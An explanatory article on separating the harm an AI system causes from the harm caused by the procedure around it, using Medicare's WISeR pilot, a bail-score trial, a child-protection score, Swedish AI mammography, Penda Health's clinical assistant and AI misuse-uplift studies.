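# Attributing harm to AI or to the procedure around it

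## Separating the AI's effect from the procedure's

Attributing harm to artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating how much of the harm in an activity an AI system causes, and how much would have happened without it. This is difficult because people usually introduce AI into activities where harm already occurs. Doctors missed tumours, drivers crashed and officials refused valid claims long before any of them used AI. Organisations that adopt an AI system also tend to change other things at the same time, such as staffing, deadlines or contracts, so the AI is only one possible reason for any later rise or fall in harm.

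Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people in the United States, offers a recent example. Doctors in its traditional branch have rarely needed permission before treating a patient; contractors checked their claims against the coverage rules, before or after payment. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes a pilot programme, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), that introduced advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states on January 1, 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, gave the reviews to private technology companies and invited them to use AI. The companies' pay depends on requests that do not end in a paid claim. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. According to Financial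 Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, CMS also maintains that the coverage rules have not changed and that AI does not make the final decision to withhold payment.

Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and denial patterns it questioned. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of these records show widespread delays and denials of care and include reports of patient harm.

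Even if all those reports are accurate, they don't show what the AI contributed. A new prior authorization requirement causes delays even when clerks handle it on paper, and a company that earns money from refusals has a reason to refuse, whatever software it uses. The AI may have made matters worse, by flagging sound requests that a hurried clinician then turned down, or better, by clearing simple requests faster than people could. Commentators already differ in emphasis, and the delays are consistent with either account. Cohen's headline puts the AI first, whereas Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticizes the administrative barriers that prior authorization creates and treats AI as one feature of the scheme.

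WISeR is a *bundled change* because it introduced AI together with other changes, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 measures their combined effect. Comparing the six companies with one another does not isolate the AI's effect either, because each company serves a single state, and any difference between two companies is also a difference between two states, such as Texas and New Jersey.

### The terms of the comparison

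A *procedure* is the whole set of people, rules, checks and tools that produces a decision or result, with or without AI. In WISeR, it includes the coverage rules, the request form, the reviewing clinician, the appeal and the payment contract. The *AI component* is the part of a procedure that an AI system performs or advises on. In WISeR, this is the software's assessment of a request against the coverage rules.

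A *baseline* is what the AI is compared with, such as the same work done without it. There are usually several possible baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists some for AI developers: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Whether the baseline should predate AI altogether matters a great deal in trials of whether AI helps wrongdoers. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same cases without the AI, and a baseline is useful to the extent that it resembles the counterfactual. For WISeR, Medicare patients of 2025 are a possible baseline, but the counterfactual is what would have happened to the patients of 2026 in the same programme without the software.

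*Absolute risk* is the total expected harm from a procedure. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm with the AI minus the expected harm under a stated baseline, and it is negative when the AI prevents more harm than it causes. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on context to give reliable absolute probabilities, while a comparison can be meaningful even when both levels are uncertain. But a marginal figure is meaningless without a baseline, and the marginal risk of WISeR's AI could be positive against one baseline and negative against another.

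The AI's causal effect on a single case is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the harm in that case with the AI and Y(0) is the harm in the same case without it. For example, suppose a patient needed an operation, and reviewers refused the request after the software flagged it. If the refusal counts as one harm, Y(1) is 1. If a clinician working without the software would have approved the request, Y(0) is 0 and the AI's effect is 1. If that clinician would also have refused it, Y(0) is 1 and the effect is zero, even though the patient was still harmed and the software was involved.

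Nobody observes both numbers for the same request, because it either went through the software or did not, and a second review without the software would take place later, with a patient who has already waited. Researchers therefore subtract the harm rate among cases without the AI from the harm rate among cases with it. The difference equals the average causal effect only if the two groups would have had the same harm rate if handled the same way. Random assignment makes that true apart from chance, but in other designs researchers have to argue for it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, restate the general result from causal theory that data without an intervention cannot by themselves establish what an intervention would do, though they can sometimes narrow the answer to a range.

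### Four situations, two of them visible

A bundled change can hide much about the separate effects of its parts. In an invented example, an office that decides claims introduces software that recommends approval or refusal, and at about the same time it halves the minutes a reviewer may spend on each file. The table gives the harms (such as wrongful refusals) per 1,000 cases for each combination of software and review time. The 1,000 cases are the *exposure*, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred.

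| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old procedure | 20 | 22 |
| Changed procedure | 21 | 35 |

With the old time limits, the software adds 2 harms, because reviewers have time to catch most of its mistakes. Shorter reviews without the software add 1. Together, the two changes add 15, because hurried reviewers accept recommendations they would once have questioned. Subtracting the separate effects of 2 and 1 leaves 12, which is the *interaction*, the part of the change in harm that appears only when the AI and the other change are both present (35 − 22 − 21 + 20 = 12).

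The AI's share of the 15 depends on which change the office makes first. If the office adds the AI first, harm goes from 20 to 22, and the AI accounts for 2. If it shortens the reviews first, adding the AI then raises harm from 21 to 35, and the AI accounts for 14. Both calculations are correct, but each attributes the interaction between the two changes to whichever comes last.

The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. The AI receives (2 + 14) / 2 = 8. The procedural change adds 1 if it comes first and 13 if it comes last, so it receives 7. The shares sum to the total of 15, and the rule in effect splits the interaction equally, giving 6 to each change. This is a reasonable way to split a bill, but it doesn't measure what either change did, because adding or removing the AI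 never alters harm by 8 in any situation in the table. The method also requires a lot of information. WISeR combined at least four changes (the approval requirement, the private reviewers, their pay and the AI), and four changes make 16 combinations and 24 possible orders.

Most practical decisions don't depend on the shares. Managers need to know that switching off the software while keeping the shorter reviews would prevent 14 harms, and that restoring the longer reviews while keeping the software would prevent 13. These figures add up to 27, well above the total rise of 15, because reversing either change also removes the interaction. Opposing advocates could therefore both be truthful if one blamed the AI for 14 of the 15 extra harms and the other blamed the shorter reviews for 13.

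An institution like the office in the example usually has only two of these figures, the 20 harms in its records from before the change and the 35 in its records from afterwards. It can calculate the rise of 15, but not how much the AI contributed. If shorter reviews without AI would have led to 34 harms instead of 21, the AI added only 1 harm to the changed procedure. If they would have led to 40, the AI prevented 5. The office's records would be the same in either case. If the office is confident that neither the shorter reviews nor the AI reduced harm, it can conclude that the missing figure is between 20 and 35. The AI then added between 0 and 15 harms to the changed procedure, which is still a wide range.

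A reader can judge any study of AI harm by asking which of the four cells its researchers observed. A trial that assigns the AI at random within one fixed procedure covers both cells of a row, so it measures the AI's effect in that row but gives no information about the other. A careful trial under the old time limits would have found an effect of 2, and a manager who relied on it while shortening the reviews would have badly underestimated the harm. A comparison of the years before and after adoption often covers only the opposite corners, 20 and 35. An incident report describes events in the bottom right-hand cell, often without the number of cases needed to calculate a rate. This is part of a wider shortage of data on outcomes.

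### What counts as a harm

The table presupposes agreement on what to count. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) show that the count depends on a default, a level of well-being chosen as the reference point. On their definition, an action harms a person only if it causes an outcome worse than both the default and the outcome of some alternative action. The size of the harm is how far the actual outcome falls below the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower.

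This example applies the definition to a delayed operation, using invented values. Immediate treatment is worth 1.0 to the patient, and treatment after six weeks is worth 0.7. The patient waits six weeks because of the review and would otherwise have been treated immediately. If the default is immediate treatment, the harm is 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the default is treatment after an ordinary review, and ordinary reviews take six weeks, the default is also worth 0.7 and the harm is zero. The patient's experience is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the default decides whether the delay counts as a harm or as a normal feature of the programme.

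Beckers and colleagues also discuss a medical example in which the choice changes how two treatments compare. Half of all untreated patients die of a certain disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments therefore have a 20% death rate, yet doctors favour Treatment 1. An earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson takes the untreated outcome as the default, so Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and reach 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2. They count a patient who dies under Treatment 1 as harmed if Treatment 2 would have cured them, which applies to 80% of the 20% who die. For Treatment 2, they count everyone it kills, including those the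 disease would have killed anyway.

The same issue arises in the table. In the changed procedure, harm rises from 21 to 35 per 1,000 when the AI is added. The AI may have harmed 14 people and helped nobody, or it may equally have spared all 21 people whom the reviewers would have harmed and harmed 35 others. The net increase is 14 in both cases, and even a perfect randomised trial could not tell them apart from the rates alone. The difference matters to the people concerned, and it may also matter legally if the 35 belong mostly to one group. Beckers and colleagues similarly observe that two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 are not equally acceptable if one harms people at random and the other concentrates the harm in a poor minority.

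### The rail principle and the trouble with bad baselines

Regulators have sometimes written the baseline into law. French rail law rests on a principle called GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent") or GAMAB. *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems* (Boucault, 2018) gives the wording from a European rail standard, which requires a new guided transport system to offer a level of risk globally at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. France has since extended the principle to automated road transport. Université Gustave Eiffel's *System approach to safety* applies it to autonomous trains, whose AI functions must keep them at least as safe as conventional trains.

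The rule mostly avoids attribution because it compares one whole system with another. In the example above, a regulator applying GAME would reject the changed procedure with AI because 35 exceeds 20, and would not have to decide whether the software or the shorter reviews were at fault. STRMTG, the French state service that oversees the safety of urban guided transport, is explicit about this in its guide for automated road vehicles, *Principe « GAME »* (2025). An operator that modifies even a single component must demonstrate safety for the complete system, including the route and the operating rules. Because the parts also have to work safely together, proof that each one is safe is not enough, and neither is a good test result for an AI component.

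Overall equivalence can allow a weakness in one device if another device or an operating rule makes up for it. A new tram line draws people out of their cars and probably saves lives on the road, but STRMTG's *Principe GAME* (2022), the corresponding guide for urban rail, forbids operators to count those lives in the tram's favour, on the ground that this would lower the safety of future systems. Operators must instead compare the tram with other trams. They also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with fewer accidents to individuals.

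Comparison with a poor baseline can hide both a high absolute risk and a harmful component. Suppose the old procedure in the example had harmed 60 people per 1,000 instead of 20. The changed procedure with AI would then be a large improvement, with a marginal risk of −25, but it would still harm 35 people per 1,000. Since the changed procedure without AI harms 21, the improvement would have come from the procedural change, and the AI would have reduced it. STRMTG guards against part of this problem by requiring the reference system to have at least two years of operation with a favourable record. Equivalence to a system with unsatisfactory safety cannot justify opening a new one. Operators must also take account of advances in good practice since the reference system was designed.

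That last requirement also addresses gradual erosion. If each new system is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, ten successive rises of 3% leave harm about a third higher than at the start. Williams and colleagues describe this kind of "boiling frog" effect among AI companies that measure their risk against their competitors'.

British safety regulation uses a stricter principle alongside such comparisons. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) explains that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means those responsible must keep reducing it until further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. If a second reviewer could bring the 35 down to 25 at modest cost, the principle would require adding one, however bad the old procedure had been. Both approaches depend on someone being able to establish how safe the new system is, and EPSF (2024), the French rail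 safety authority, warns that machine learning makes this difficult in new ways, for example when software replaces a driver in reading trackside signals.

### Extensions of old risks, or joint products

Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) describes a proposal by Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and his colleagues Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci. They urged the US standards agency NIST to presume that AI risks are extensions of the risks of other technology unless someone proves otherwise. Their reasons are largely practical. Lenders' credit scores raised problems of racial and sexual bias long before AI, and the law already had ways of assigning liability for accidents with automated machines. AI systems will also work inside older information systems, so separate rules for AI would split the management of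 what is really one system. Grotto accepts that some risks are new. Security teams can list and patch ordinary software flaws, but a weakness in a machine-learning model may be inherent in the way it learned its task, and an attacker can exploit it with slightly distorted data.

This is sensible advice about where to begin, but the presumption concerns the kind of risk, not its size. A wrongful refusal is an old kind of harm, yet in the table the AI still adds 14 of them to the changed procedure. The presumption was meant to be open to rebuttal, but to show that the AI adds something beyond the older risk, a critic needs the cells that institutions seldom record. The presumption may therefore survive simply because nobody collected the data.

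An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, by contrast, treats harms as joint products of technical, human and organisational parts, and criticises the habit of tracing risk from a model down to its consequences. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. Attention went to the broken levee, and the authorities built a flood-control system for $14.5 billion. But the storm, depleted public services and other decaying infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and a new levee addresses only one of the causes. For AI, the essay recommends starting with the harm, mapping the system that produces it, and only then deciding where to intervene.

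Without denying that components have effects, the essay implies that dividing a harm into shares can mislead. The table supports this, since 12 of the 15 extra harms belong to neither change alone. Someone who reads "8 for the AI, 7 for the procedure" might expect that removing the AI would remove 8 harms, when it would remove 14. I think the argument goes too far if taken as a case against measurement, because the 14 is a valid number that a manager would want to know. Joint production rules out a unique division of blame, but it still allows an answer to what would happen if the AI were removed and everything else stayed the same.

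The essay's harder challenge is to the words "everything else stayed". It draws on Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum's idea of a "handoff", which holds that automating a step always changes how the other parts of the system work. Reviewers who receive recommendations read files differently, and managers set workloads expecting the software to help. In WISeR the missing cell would be the same approval requirement, with the same private companies and pay, but with people doing all the reviewing. No such programme exists, so a researcher who wanted to estimate its harms would first have to decide how many reviewers it employs and how long each may spend on a request. The effect credited to the AI would depend on those decisions.

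## Randomised trials in courts, child protection and medicine

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person can leave jail on a signature alone or must first deposit cash bail. In a trial there, researchers gave the judge a computed risk score in randomly chosen cases and withheld it in the rest. The court and its rules were the same for both groups, so the trial, unlike WISeR, allows a comparison of decisions made with and without the software under the same procedure.

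Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed the first part of the data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, is a simple statistical instrument, not a language model. It uses nine factors from a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation of either release on a signature or cash bail, and the judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

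The data cover 1,891 first arrests. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a preprint with the same main title, give the counts for each group. The judge demanded cash bail in 238 of 943 cases (25.2%) without the score and in 243 of 948 (25.6%) with it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 76% of cases when the judge could see it and in 70% when the judge could not, so the score had some influence on which people had to pay.

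Better decisions would mean fewer mistakes of two kinds: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. For new crimes, which occurred in about a quarter of cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in either kind of mistake or in the total. They also found none in separate analyses of men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants.

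### The selective-labels problem

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have offended on release, so nobody can tell from that case whether the detention was needless. Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, because the decision under study also determines which outcomes researchers can see. Researchers can see how some Dane County defendants behave after paying bail, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a person with money at stake may behave differently from one who has only signed a promise.

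In a hypothetical experiment, a court randomly assigns 1,000 cases to the judge alone and 1,000 to the judge with a score.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 610 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Detained, behaviour on release unknown | 250 | 260 |

Mistaken releases fell from 150 to 130. The last row includes the needless detentions but doesn't count them separately. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so the number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released, T, is the same in both. The judge alone released 600 of them and so needlessly detained T − 600. With the score, the judge released 610 and needlessly detained T − 610. Needless detentions therefore fell by 10, whatever T is, and total mistakes fell by 30.

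The levels remain unknown. T is at least 610, because the court released that many such people in the second group. It is at most 850, because the first group contains only 250 people whose behaviour nobody saw. The judge deciding alone may therefore have needlessly detained between 10 and 250 people.

Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told defendants their scores and they changed their behaviour. The proof also assumes that a judge's decision does not depend on whether the judge saw a score in earlier cases. In the two-by-two table, their trial covers the top row, which is the existing procedure without and with AI.

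The trial had no group in which the score alone decided, so the score's performance can only be bounded. When the score and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the difference in their error rates. In the 943 cases decided without the score, it would have recommended bail for 195 people whom the judge released, and their behaviour is on record. It would have recommended release in another 89 cases where the judge demanded bail. If all 89 people would have stayed out of trouble without bail, the score was right each time and the judge wrong, and if all would have offended, the reverse is true. The difference in error rates is therefore uncertain by 2 × 89/943, or about 19 percentage points. Combining the trial's two groups narrows the range to about 15 points or less.

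Even on the assumptions most favourable to the score, following it would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The two did not differ significantly in mistaken releases. The choice between them therefore depends on how one weighs the two errors, and the data clearly favour the judge only if a needless demand for bail counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a release followed by a new crime. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open language model that Meta has since replaced, and its decisions were also harsher than the judge's.

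These interim results cover the first 12 of the trial's 30 months and about 40% of its cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. The results are consistent with the wider literature. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews research on AI in criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If that is right, the score probably causes little of the harm, or of any improvement, in a bail system where judges may ignore it.

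### A score for child-protection workers

A similarly simple tool seems to have made more difference in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a county agency where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. The tool gives a score from 1 to 20, calculated with a LASSO regression, a standard statistical method that selects the most useful of many candidate variables. The score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, mainly from the household's past contact with the agency. It doesn't take the new allegation into account, so the workers always have important information that the score leaves out.

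Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have the score available or not. In the control group, workers still looked up the case in the same software but saw no score. The trial therefore covers both cells of the top row, and even the extra step of opening the software is the same in both groups.

The outcomes came from hospital records, which include a child's injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family, so the main comparison avoids the selective-labels problem. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 166 to about 132 per 1,000 children. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.068), and a 95% interval calculated from its standard error runs from 71 fewer admissions to 3 more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds in advance but not the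 way of combining them, and a plain count of the relevant visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100). The score probably reduced harm, but by how much is uncertain.

Workers who had the score seem to have chosen better which children to investigate, but on grounds other than the score itself. The agency carried out no more investigations with the score than without it, either overall or among high-scoring children. The children workers decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. Custody, siblings and recent changes in the family also came up somewhat more often in the meeting notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the new allegation.

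The trial's results do not rule out a simpler explanation, that seeing any number reminded workers to think about the family's past. The effect attributed to the AI component includes everything that came with displaying a score, including any reminder that a printed card might have given just as well. A third group of cases, with such a card and no score, would have separated the effect of the reminder from that of the AI component.

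Colorado law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history, so the trial could not include a group in which the score alone determined who was investigated. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of using the score alone, with assumptions that favour the score. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, workers with the score still did slightly better than the score alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

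### Mammography with fewer readers

The trials in Wisconsin and Colorado added a score to a procedure and changed little else. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening added AI and also changed the number of human readers. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software in the AI group rated each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to examine.

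Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was *interval cancer*, a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds in a woman whose last screening found nothing. Some are cancers that the readers missed. According to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, and the interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 with standard reading.

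With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported reading was worse by more than a fixed margin. It was not, but whether it was better is still open. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the 12% fall non-significant, and counts this small are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more. The panel also reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, while doing 44% less reading. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and both groups had the same specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared).

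The trial compared two readers without AI to mostly one reader with AI, which are opposite corners of the two-by-two table. It is good evidence about the whole package, which is what a screening programme would adopt, but it does not isolate the AI's contribution. If removing the second radiologist never increases the number of cancers found, a single radiologist without AI would have found at most 5.0 per 1,000, so the AI added at least 1.4 per 1,000 to the changed procedure. The trial gives no similar minimum for adding AI to two full human readings.

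The untested combination of one reader and no AI is also hard to define, because in the trial the software chose which women got a second radiologist. Without the software, a programme would have to choose them by age, by breast density or at random, or choose none, and each option would create a different baseline.

Other researchers have studied the combinations that MASAI left out. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in another study, ScreenTrustCAD, using AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists outperformed conventional reading.

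A single table filled in from these studies would be unreliable. Korea's single readers found 5.01 cancers per 1,000 and Sweden's double readers found 5.0, but the similarity is more plausibly due to differences between the two countries' women and radiologists than to a second radiologist finding nothing extra. The systematic review averages MASAI, AI-STREAM and a comparison from ScreenTrustCAD in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists, but it advises against using the average because the three trials addressed different questions.

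### The same assistant with and without coaching

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Its assistant, AI Consult, passes a clinician's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o during the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge the warning but may then disregard it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the assistant. Within each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly assigned clinicians, rather than patients, to work with the assistant (57) or without it (49). Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which funded the study.

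A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the assistant. In the main period, from March 1 to April 18, 2025, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, so the marginal risk was negative but the absolute risk stayed high.

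The benefit was mostly smaller in the preceding month, which Penda treated as an induction period. The table shows the reduction in errors among clinicians who had the assistant, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
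| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The underlying model was the same in both periods. During the first month, Penda revised the prompts and the thresholds for warnings, and its engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, Penda also coached clinicians to use the assistant. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained its strengths and limits, and Penda told clinicians how often they left a red warning unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the control group, where the software ran but nobody saw its warnings.

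Korom and colleagues regard the stronger results as evidence that the coaching worked. That is plausible, but the prompts, the speed and the clinicians' experience had changed too. The difference between the periods is also uncertain. A rough test based on the published intervals gives p-values of about 0.07 for the change in the effect on treatment and 0.18 for the change in the effect on diagnosis, and the effect on the choice of tests changed in the opposite direction.

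In the induction period, the study compares Penda's ordinary practice with and without the assistant, which is the top row of the two-by-two table. In the main period, Penda directed its coaching and rankings at the AI group, so the comparison is again between opposite corners of the table. The study has no group for the remaining cell, clinicians with similar coaching and rankings but no AI, and such a group could have improved a lot. A few years earlier, Penda had introduced rule-based reminders without AI, along with other efforts to raise quality, and adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months.

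The physicians on the panel also judged written records, not the care itself. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the control group. A fuller note can make the same examination look better. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the control group told Penda that they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant (p = 0.234), and about 60% of patients did not respond.

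### What random assignment leaves open

Even a well-run trial is usually too small to measure rare harms. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found none in which the assistant's advice had caused harm. By a common rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in *n* cases may still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. Even if staff reported every harm, the true rate for the 20,589 visits in the AI group could therefore be as high as about one in 6,900. At Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would be about 58 patients a year. Interval cancers are more common, but if AI-supported reading does reduce them by 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to confirm it, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

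The safety reports included one death in each group. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software, running silently, had flagged the danger. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died early in the induction period. The assistant had recommended giving oxygen, but its red warnings did not reliably appear on the screen at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A comparison of death rates counts the infant's death against the AI group, although the failure may have been in the display rather than the model's advice.

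Long delays raise a different problem, because the software will have changed by the time long-term results arrive. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* quotes Dr Lång, of the MASAI team, who wants studies of later screening rounds to establish the long-term benefits and risks. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that version 2.1 gave the top rating to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Under MASAI's rule, a second radiologist reads any scan given the top rating, so updating the software would also change the human part of the procedure.

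Control staff may also learn from the AI. The Dane County judge decided cases both with and without the score and may have started to weigh the same facts in both. Suppose seeing the score prevents 30 mistakes per 1,000 cases, and what the judge has learned from it prevents 20 per 1,000 in the cases without it. The trial would then show a benefit of only 10 per 1,000. At Penda, one clinician described a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the assistant, but the silent warnings suggest that it was small. The share of visits that triggered a red warning at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group.

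A trial can also overstate the benefit of AI when the same person alternates between working with and without it. If people who rely on AI lose some of their own skill, as some evidence about doctors suggests, their unaided work becomes a weaker baseline. Randomly assigning whole courts or clinics to work with or without AI keeps the two groups of staff separate, but it requires many courts or clinics.

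Results may not carry over to other institutions either. Penda had spent years building its digital records, and it tailored the assistant to Kenyan guidelines and its own clinics. The Colorado workers decided in groups and had information that the score lacked, and Grimon and Mills think both may have contributed to the score's success. A trial in one county's court is also not enough to predict what happens when a whole state requires its judges to consult a score, as Kentucky did.

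### A trial with four arms

To separate the AI from the procedure, researchers would have to assign both at random. At Penda, a trial of this kind would have four groups of clinicians:

- ordinary practice
- the assistant without coaching
- coaching without the assistant, with rankings based on physicians' reviews of past records
- the assistant and coaching together

Comparing the four groups would show the assistant's effect with and without coaching, and therefore how much coaching changes that effect. No group would receive worse care than Penda's patients already do. The same design would be harder to justify in Swedish breast screening, because some women would have their mammograms read by only one radiologist and no AI.

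The main difficulty is the number of cases needed. In the claims office with 20, 22, 21 and 35 harms per 1,000, a trial comparing only the old procedure without AI and the changed procedure with AI would need about 3,700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the interaction of 12 per 1,000 would take about 20,800 cases across four groups. For the same total number of cases, the estimated interaction has about four times the variance of the simple comparison, because it combines four uncertain rates instead of two, and each rate comes from a quarter of the cases instead of half. Detecting an interaction half the size would take roughly four times as many cases.

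These figures assume that each case is randomised separately. Coaching applies to a clinician rather than a single visit, so it has to be randomised by clinician. One clinician's visits tend to resemble one another, so each additional visit provides less new information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of cases per clinician and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 cases per clinician and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample rises from 20,800 cases to about 41,000. The institution must also run two procedures side by side for months, train staff in both and keep each group from adopting the other's methods.

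An institution that has already chosen its new procedure can run a smaller trial. The claims office could shorten its reviews everywhere and assign only the software at random. It would need about 4,300 cases to detect the software's effect when reviews are short, but it would not learn whether shortening them had been a mistake.

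## Trials of AI as help to wrongdoers, and the choice of baseline

To measure how much AI helps wrongdoers, researchers recruit volunteers, give some of them AI, and compare how well the two groups do a task that a wrongdoer would also face. They call the increase in success that comes from having AI *uplift*. They use volunteers because they can't run the experiment on criminals, and they need a group without AI because nobody keeps records of how people who wanted to build a weapon or run a scam did before AI, as a clinic does for its patients.

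Much dangerous information was public before chatbots existed, so a model's answer can look alarming yet add nothing to what a search engine would have found. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what open documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide.

Misuse trials also measure harm less directly than medical trials do. The Swedish screening trial counted cancers and the Colorado trial counted injured children, whereas a misuse trial counts completed exercises or grades written plans. Even a precise uplift figure doesn't show how many people would try to cause harm, or how many of them would later fail for other reasons.

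### Six steps to a marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for judging what AI adds to misuse. They were concerned with open models, whose *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A developer cannot recall such a model after release and usually cannot see how people use it. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

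1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources
2. establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence of the marginal risk that remains in spite of those defences
5. consider how easily defenders could adapt
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Phishing emails show why an assessment of harm should consider defences before evidence that a model helps wrongdoers. A model may write a more convincing email than a fraudster could, but spam filters check emails regardless of who or what wrote them. If the filters stop nearly all of the extra emails, the model has made fraudsters more productive without causing much more fraud.

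Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies, one each on targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. They found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not by themselves establish an increased risk from open models.

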